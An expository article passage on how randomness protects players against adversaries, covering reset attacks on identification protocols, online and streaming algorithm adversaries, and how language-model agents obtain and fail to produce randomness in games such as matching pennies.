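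The random value r hides the secret x, because for every x from 0 to 10 there is an r that fits the verifier's equation, r + 2x = 7. He could narrow this down only by finding the exponent that produces 16 or 13, which is quick here but not with numbers hundreds of digits long.

### Asking a second question

Now suppose an opponent plays the verifier. After receiving the answer 7, he returns the prover to the state it was in just after it sent 16, so its random value is still 4. This time he sends the challenge 5. The prover answers 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6. He now has two equations modulo 11:

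r + 2x = 7 and r + 5x = 6.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x ≡ −1 ≡ 10 (mod 11). Since 3 × 4 ≡ 1 (mod 11), he multiplies both sides by 4 and gets x ≡ 40 ≡ 7 (mod 11). He now knows the secret and can impersonate the prover.

In this attack, the opponent only stops the tape from changing. He neither reads nor sets it, so the attack falls outside the four degrees of access in matching pennies. A better source of randomness wouldn't help the prover, because the subtraction removes r whatever its value.

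*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) describes how an attacker could rerun a captured smartcard on the same random bits. The attacker may be unable to read the card's memory, but can disconnect its battery to return it to an initial state, and use it from that state repeatedly. Forcing a device to crash can have the same effect if it resumes from an older state.

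### Why the definitions rely on rerunning

Bellare and colleagues point out that the same attack breaks every identification protocol based on a proof of knowledge. Cryptographers say a prover knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could obtain the secret by running and resetting the prover. The extractor normally exists only in the security proof, but an opponent who can reset the real prover can run the extractor himself and obtain the secret.

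The definition of *zero knowledge* uses the same power against the verifier. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it that he couldn't have worked out alone. To prove this, cryptographers describe a simulator that doesn't know the secret but can still produce convincing conversations with the verifier's program.

In our example, the simulator guesses that the challenge will be 5 and picks an answer, say 3. It then calculates that the first number must be 2 for the check to pass, because 2³ and 2 × 13⁵ both equal 8 modulo 23. It sends 2 to the verifier's program. If the program replies with 5, the conversation is complete. If not, the simulator returns the program to its starting state, with the same random tape, and tries again with a new guess. This takes about 11 tries on average. Long challenges would take far too many tries, so some protocols use a one-bit challenge,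 which the simulator guesses in two tries on average, and repeat the exchange many times.

A real prover must not be able to reset the verifier and get the same challenge again. If it could, a prover without the secret could wait for the challenge 5, reset the verifier, and then send 2 followed by 3.

### Coins that change with the question

Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (1999), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, constructed proofs that stay zero-knowledge even if the verifier resets the prover and makes it reuse its random tape. These proofs show that a statement is true, not that the prover knows a secret, so they don't contradict the result about extractors. Bellare and colleagues used the same technique to repair identification protocols like Schnorr's.

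In the repaired protocol, before the prover sends anything, the verifier commits to his challenge by sending a value that fixes it without revealing it. The prover then computes its random value by applying a keyed pseudorandom function to this commitment. Such a function always gives the same output for the same key and input, but its outputs look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. The protocol then continues as before, except that the verifier opens the commitment instead of choosing a challenge.

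Suppose the opponent seals the challenge 2 and the function gives 4. The prover sends 16, he opens the envelope, and he gets the answer 7. He now has two ways to use a reset:

- He can return the prover to the point where it has just sent 16. The envelope still contains 2, so he can only ask the same question and get 7 again.
- He can return it to the start and seal the challenge 5. The function now gives a different value, say 8. The prover sends 2⁸ modulo 23, which is 3, and answers 8 + 5 × 7 = 43, which leaves 10.

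In the second case, his equations are r + 2x = 7 and s + 5x = 10, with a new unknown s. Every secret from 0 to 10 still fits them.

The prover needs both the envelope and the function. Without the envelope, it has to choose its random value before it receives the challenge, so the value can't depend on the challenge. If it has the envelope but not the function, the opponent can restart it, seal a different challenge, and the prover will use 4 again.

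Bellare and colleagues prove that if an opponent sends the prover q messages, his chance of impersonating it is at most the sum of q times his advantage in telling the function from true randomness, his chance of breaking the commitment, and the chance that someone fools the original protocol without resets.

The repaired prover needs truly random bits only once, to create its key. Canetti and colleagues recommend their protocols for devices that can't reliably generate random bits or keep a record of earlier runs.

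A prover can also identify itself without using random bits. The verifier sends a random string and the prover signs it with a deterministic signature scheme, so an opponent who resets the prover learns nothing he couldn't have learned by requesting another signature without a reset. Randomized signature schemes may not be safe here, because the opponent could obtain signatures on different strings made with the same random bits.

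*Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (Micali and Reyzin, 2001) reduced the exchange to three messages, the fewest possible, for verifiers who register a public key and use it a limited number of times. *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* (Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues) studies protocols that must stay secure when either party can reset the other.

### What the key can't protect

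The repair depends on the key staying secret. If the opponent learned the key, he could compute the 4 from his own envelope. A single answer would then give him 4 + 2x = 7, so 2x = 3 and x = 7, without any reset. An opponent who can read the whole program doesn't need the key, because he can read x directly.

In a program game, everyone can read the source code, so a key written into a program is not secret. Suppose the owner's program in matching pennies chooses heads or tails by applying a keyed function to the opponent's source code. The opponent, who wins if the pennies match, writes a program that shows heads and computes how the owner's program will respond. If it will show tails, he adds a space to his code and computes the response again. He needs two tries on average to find a version that wins.

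Hiding the key wouldn't be enough either if he could run her keyed program before the match. He could try versions of his text until one got heads, then use that one in the match. This would work because the repair changes the coins only when the question changes. Repeating the coins is harmless in an identification protocol, where the opponent learns nothing new from a repeated answer, but in matching pennies he wants to know the answer in advance. The owner needs bits that are generated only after he submits his final text.

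### Opponents who watch the answers

An online algorithm has to answer requests one at a time, without knowing what comes next. The theory of online algorithms sorts opponents by what they know at each step. Albers explains in *Online algorithms* that the opponent always knows the algorithm, but may or may not see the results of its past random choices.

The classic example is a computer with a small, fast memory, or cache. Suppose the cache holds 100 out of 101 pages. Each request for the missing page is a miss, and the algorithm must throw out another page to make room for it. We compare the algorithm's number of misses with the fewest possible for the same requests, calculated in hindsight.

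Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three opponents, who write the requests and also have to serve them with a cache of their own:

- The *oblivious* opponent writes the whole list of requests in advance and then serves it in the cheapest way.
- The *adaptive online* opponent sees each of the algorithm's answers before he makes the next request, but must serve each request himself as soon as he makes it.
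- The *adaptive offline* opponent also sees each answer, but serves all his requests at the end, when he knows the whole list.

Any of these opponents can force a deterministic algorithm to load at least 100 times as many pages as necessary. The opponent always requests the page that the algorithm has just thrown out, so the algorithm has to load a page for every request. Someone who knew the whole list of requests would throw out the page whose next request was furthest away, and so would load a page at most once in 100 requests.

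Randomness helps a great deal against the oblivious opponent, who can't tell which page is missing. The best randomised algorithm loads at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100 times as many pages as the minimum possible, or about 5.2 times. But an adaptive opponent sees which page the algorithm threw out and can request it immediately, so the algorithm again has to load a page on every request.

Both adaptive opponents learn about past coin flips from the algorithm's answers, and neither can see future flips. The online opponent is weaker because his later requests depend on those future flips, so he doesn't know which page he will need last. The offline opponent can wait until all the coins have been flipped before deciding how to serve the requests.

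Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomness doesn't help against the offline opponent in any problem of this kind where each request has finitely many possible answers. If a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against him, a deterministic algorithm does too.

The proof treats the requests and answers as a game, which the opponent wins if the algorithm's cost ever exceeds the target. If the opponent had a strategy that was certain to win, it would work against every sequence of answers, whatever coins the algorithm flipped, so no randomised algorithm could meet the target. If a randomised algorithm does meet the target, the opponent therefore has no such strategy. After each request there must then be an answer that still leaves him without one, and a deterministic algorithm can meet the target by always giving such an answer.

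The theorem gives no method for finding these answers. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game from Deng and Mahajan in which a computable randomised algorithm matches the lowest possible cost, but no computable deterministic algorithm achieves any fixed ratio to that cost.

Researchers still use the theorem to show that deterministic algorithms exist. *Deterministic Online Bipartite Edge Coloring* (2024) finds a randomised algorithm that colours the links of a network as its nodes arrive and works against adaptive opponents, then uses the theorem to show that a deterministic one exists. But the theorem can fail when several computers share the work, as Boyar, Ellen and Larsen show in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (2020).

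### An opponent who sees everything except the next coin

*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) studies an opponent who can see an algorithm's memory, which its answers alone may not reveal. The algorithm reads a stream of items too long to store and keeps an estimate of some total. In each round, the opponent chooses the next item, then the algorithm draws new random bits, updates its memory and gives its estimate. The opponent sees the estimate, the entire memory and the random bits before the next round.

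Random bits can help the algorithm even though it has no secret key. Counting a million 1s exactly takes 20 bits of memory. A Morris counter instead stores a number v, which each new 1 raises by one with probability 2⁻ᵛ, and estimates the count as 2ᵛ − 1. After a million 1s, v is around 20, which fits into five bits. Finer steps make the estimate more accurate. When v is 10, the opponent knows that the next 1 will raise it with probability 1/1024, but the algorithm draws the random bits that decide this only after the opponent has sent that 1.

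Ajtai and colleagues prove that Morris counters work against this opponent, while a deterministic counter needs as much memory as exact counting, up to a constant factor. If he could see each round's random bits in advance, he could send a 1 only when the counter's stored value, v, was going to stay the same. After the first 1, v would stay at 1 no matter how many more he sent.

If an algorithm has to keep using the same random bits, an opponent who sees them can make its answer badly wrong. For example, a well-known method for estimating the sum of the squared counts of all items gives each possible item a random sign at the start, adds up the signs of the items that arrive, and squares the total. An opponent who has seen the signs can send 1,000 different items that all have a plus sign. The correct answer is 1,000, but the method gives 1,000,000.

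Random bits that the opponent has already seen can still be useful if the opponent's computing power is limited. To estimate how many different items are present, an algorithm by Ajtai and colleagues divides the possible items into blocks and keeps a short summary of each block, computed with a public random matrix. It then counts the blocks whose summary isn't zero. With a million possible items in blocks of 100, this count is too low by at most a factor of 100, unless the opponent finds a combination of items that gives a nonempty block a summary of zero. Such a combination may exist, but finding one means solving a lattice problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

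Another way to limit the opponent is to restrict his memory. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, 2025) studies an opponent who sees only the latest estimate and can remember k bits from earlier rounds. For many problems, the paper's algorithms need memory proportional to 2ᵏ, so they are practical only when k is very small.

Ajtai and colleagues prove that, against a white-box opponent with unlimited computing power, estimating the number of different items to within a certain constant factor takes memory proportional to n, the number of possible items. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, report a recent result that extends this to every constant factor.

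Woodruff and Zhou also give a version of the original bound for an algorithm that can hide k random bits from the opponent. Such an algorithm still needs memory at least proportional to n/2ᵏ. Roughly, the proof replaces the algorithm with 2ᵏ copies, one for each possible value of the hidden bits. No bits remain hidden in the combined set of copies, so the copies need memory proportional to n between them. With a billion possible items, ten hidden bits can lower the bound by a factor of about a thousand, and with 30 the bound rules out almost nothing.

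## Language-model agents: who sets the seed, and where outside randomness can come from

An attacker has to capture a smartcard before he can make it reuse its random bits. Whoever runs a language model can make it reuse random bits at any time, because the bits come from the computer that hosts the model.

### How a model's next word is drawn

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then uses a random number to pick one.

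Suppose the network gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and "tails" 0.4. The sampler assigns the numbers from 0 to 0.6 to heads and the rest, up to 1, to tails. It then gets a number from the host's generator. If the number is 0.37, the sampler prints "heads", and if it is 0.83, it prints "tails".

A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities first. At temperature 2, the 0.6 drops to about 0.55, and at temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.69. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token and needs no random number.

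The generator computes its numbers from a seed, so *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) treats a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and the seed. Anyone who has all three and the model's weights (the numbers that define the network) can in principle repeat a run word for word.

An agent's owner who rents the model over the internet usually has neither the weights nor the seed. The company that hosts the model has the weights and can set the seed, so it can control the random bits used in the live run. An opponent who rents the same model and has the owner's prompt can only run copies of the agent on new random numbers. He can then estimate the odds of each action, as in mixed-strategy simulation.

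If the model reasons before it answers, the sampler may make thousands of random draws before it reaches the move. The probability of each move then depends on all the reasoning the model might have written, so even an opponent who has the weights would have to estimate it by running the model many times.

### Why the same run may come out differently

Language models often produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the text should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test that ran Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight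 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also matter, and that a small rounding difference early on can grow into a different line of reasoning.

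This noise doesn't reliably hide an owner's moves. The server gives the same output whenever it processes the same set of requests, so an operator who kept a full record could repeat the run. An opponent might also influence the batch size by sending his own requests. The operator can also remove the noise altogether. When Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method.

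The noise is also a poor source of randomness. Rounding changes a token only when the choice is very close. If it moved the 0.6 in our example by 0.001, it would change the result in one draw out of a thousand. An opponent who bet on "Queens" would be right 99.2% of the time. Predicting the whole text would be much harder, since even the most common version appeared only 78 times, but a move in a game may be a single word, and then the opponent needs to predict only that word.

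### Asking a model to toss a coin

A secret seed protects the owner only if the network's probabilities are spread out. If the network gives heads a probability of 0.999, nearly every random number leads to heads, and an opponent can predict the move after running a copy once.

Language models tend to repeat the same answer even when a user asks them to randomise. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" twice in 100 separate runs. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference, and seven other models also nearly always gave whichever answer was meant to be more likely.

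In a version of matching pennies, the models calculated the correct probabilities but did not choose their moves with those probabilities. Yang and Zhang suspect this is partly because training rewards models for finding the one right answer to a question.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models with and without a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In one task, the prompt stated a probability for each of two actions, and the model had to choose each action with that probability. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. Without the tool, every model missed the stated probabilities by slightly more than 15.4 percentage points on average, which is the error of a model that tosses a fair coin at 50% and otherwise always takes the likelier action.

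| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with it | Used the tool in the game with a raised prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (highest prize only) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

The errors with the tool are about what chance alone would produce, given the number of runs. (Foster ran the first three models less often, so chance has more effect on their figures.)

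The last column comes from a game in which the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. With the smallest stakes and the highest prize, a player who wants to match gets $80 for matching on the first action, $20 for matching on the second, and $10 otherwise. The opponent gets $20 if they differ and $10 if they match. Despite the unequal prizes, the matching player should choose each action half the time, because the opponent could exploit a player who favoured either one. Without the tool, all six models chose the action with the bigger prize at least 95% of the time. By our calculation, an opponent who knows this can limit such a player to an average of about $10.50, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

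Many of the models' written explanations gave the equilibrium probabilities and then a reason for picking one action anyway. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose the action with the bigger prize. Even when the tool was available, an opponent could gain about 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool most of the time and used it well. Nemotron used it even more often than Luna but still played one side of the game badly.

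A model can choose each of two actions half the time without choosing randomly. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 played the matching side 1,440 times and always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. An opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted every choice.

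Models that can see their earlier choices also tend to switch too often. When Foster asked six models for a fair coin ten times in a row, five switched actions between 80% and 99% of the time. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain between 0.6 and 0.98 a round against those five. Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, so an opponent could have predicted the tenth choice from the first nine. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48 sequences.

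The language of the prompt can matter too. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, without reasoning first. They scored the results from 0, for always picking the same option, to 1, for picking all options equally often. On the English text tasks, Kimi K2.5 had the highest score, 0.78, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest, 0.11. With two options, a score of 0.78 would mean picking the favourite about 77% of the time, and 0.11 would mean about 98.5%. On the Chinese versions of the tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.18.

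### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba got much better coin tosses from a model without giving it a tool. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the string. One method the models came up with is to add the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by a number and take the remainder. If the string is "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which total 243. Dividing by 2 leaves 1, which could stand for tails. To get heads 30% of the time, the model can divide by 10 instead and choose heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so the result is tails.

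The characters needn't be perfectly random. Suppose each one independently has an odd code 80% of the time. The sum of n codes is then even with probability (1 + (−0.6)ⁿ)/2. For ten characters, this is about 50.3%, so the choice is almost fair.

With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 matched a 30–70 split about as closely as an ordinary pseudorandom generator did. It also averaged a score of about zero in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten bots that look for patterns in their opponent's play. When it could choose freely, it lost consistently. The method can fail if a model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character of a string that usually starts the same way.

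The calculation spreads out the randomness in the string but adds none. The model samples the characters as tokens, so their randomness comes from the sampler and ultimately from the host's seed. The bots saw only the moves, but an opponent with the weights, prompt and seed could reproduce the string and work out the move. Anyone who read the string before making their own move could also work it out.

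Misaki and Akiba also had a model write strings at temperature 0, where the sampler uses no random numbers. The longer the model reasoned, the harder the strings were to compress. But apart from rounding noise, the weights and the prompt determine these strings, so, like the binary counting sequence in matching pennies, they look random only to someone who can't repeat the process.

A model can also work through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in writing, but it still needs a seed. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models don't take a seed from the system clock unless told to, and that a fixed seed elsewhere in the system can undermine the result. The paper suggests giving models a separate sampler that keeps its state between calls.

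### When the model writes the program

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had language models write Python programs that played program games for them. The host draws random values at two times. The sampler's draws help determine which program the model writes. Because these draws happen before submission, they hide nothing from an opponent who reads the code. The program can draw its own values later, in the live run.

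The rules let the programs use Python's random functions but not import anything, so the values come from the computer that runs the match. Normally, neither player knows the seed. But these functions share one generator within a Python process. If the host ran both programs in the same process, the first one could reset the generator with a seed of its choice, which would determine the other's bits. It could also save the generator's state, look at the next number and restore the state. The host can prevent both by running each program in a separate process.

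Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models could read such programs. They took 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 85 of them randomised, and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time. The models did worse on randomised programs, perhaps partly because the code alone doesn't determine what happens in a given run. For example, a program that defects with 10% probability in each round will still cooperate for all ten rounds in about 35% of runs.

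Pairs of Kimi K2 agents then rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and each agent could read the other's previous program. In one match, the players moved around a small grid collecting coins. One agent noted that its opponent's program was "fully deterministic" and wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, then picked the move with the best result. The prediction used a rule taken from the opponent's previous program, so it would have failed if the opponent had changed that rule. It would also have been less reliable if the opponent had chosen randomly between equally good moves.

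In another experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs that cooperated if the other program's text was similar enough to their own. Although the agents wrote separately, their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only if the two texts are identical, would almost certainly have defected.

### Hardware and quantum sources

A hardware generator measures a physical process that is hard to predict, such as electrical noise in a chip, and turns the measurements into bits. It has no seed to steal, but the buyer has to trust that the manufacturer hasn't hidden a seeded generator in the chip. Statistical tests can't rule this out because, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) notes, passing them doesn't guarantee that a generator is good.

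Quantum experiments can give stronger evidence. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu et al., 2025) describes how a client can get random bits over the internet from a 56-qubit quantum computer without trusting its operator. The client uses a small random seed to generate "challenge" circuits, sends them to the quantum computer, and checks the results. The quantum computer answers each challenge by measuring its qubits, and the outcome is random. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer would take too long to produce equally convincing results. The operator also can't prepare answers beforehand, because it can't predict the challenges.

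Results that pass the check are therefore evidence that the server created new randomness on demand, provided that the task is too hard for ordinary computers. Liu and colleagues stress that this is useful for lotteries, where the participants may not trust each other. But the certificate doesn't keep the bits secret from the server's operator, who sees the measurements before the client does, so the owner in matching pennies shouldn't get her bits from a server that her opponent runs.

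The University of Colorado Boulder runs CURBy, a public beacon that publishes random values for anyone to use. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) presents the experiment behind it. The "nonlocal" advantage is the one in Aaronson's game for two separated players. As in that game, the evidence that the values are random depends on the devices being unable to coordinate, not on any task being too hard for a computer. "Traceable" means that users can check how the beacon produced the values.

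### Before and after publication

Suppose the owner's program will choose heads or tails using a bit that a beacon publishes at noon. An opponent who finishes his simulations at 11:59 can't have used the real bit, because it didn't exist yet. He can run copies of the program on made-up bits and learn that it shows heads on 0 and tails on 1, but he can't learn which bit the beacon will publish. If he has to choose his side before noon, he can only guess.

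At 12:01 the opponent can read the beacon's real bit, run a copy of the program on it, and show the same side. A beacon gives all the players the same random bits, which helps programs coordinate, but anyone who moves after the bits are published can read them first.

The owner can combine the beacon's bit with a private bit from her host, showing heads if the two agree and tails if they differ. The table gives her average payoff in matching pennies. These payoffs hold if the opponent doesn't control the beacon and can calculate the private bit only if he knows the host's seed.

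| Source of the choice | He moves before noon, seed unknown | He moves before noon, seed known | He moves after noon, seed unknown | He moves after noon, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's private bit | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Beacon's bit | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A language-model agent usually receives a beacon's value through its host, just as it receives the result of a random-number tool. A dishonest host could replace either with a number of its own. Outsiders might never find out if the tool is private, but a beacon's values are public, so anyone can later check whether the agent's move matches the published value.

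This check works only if the agent turns the value into a move by a fixed rule. For example, a host could use the noon value as the sampler's seed. Anyone with the weights and the prompt could then repeat the run, as long as the host had removed the rounding noise. The owner must also say beforehand which value she will use. If she could pick from ten published bits after seeing them, she could justify showing heads unless all ten were tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.
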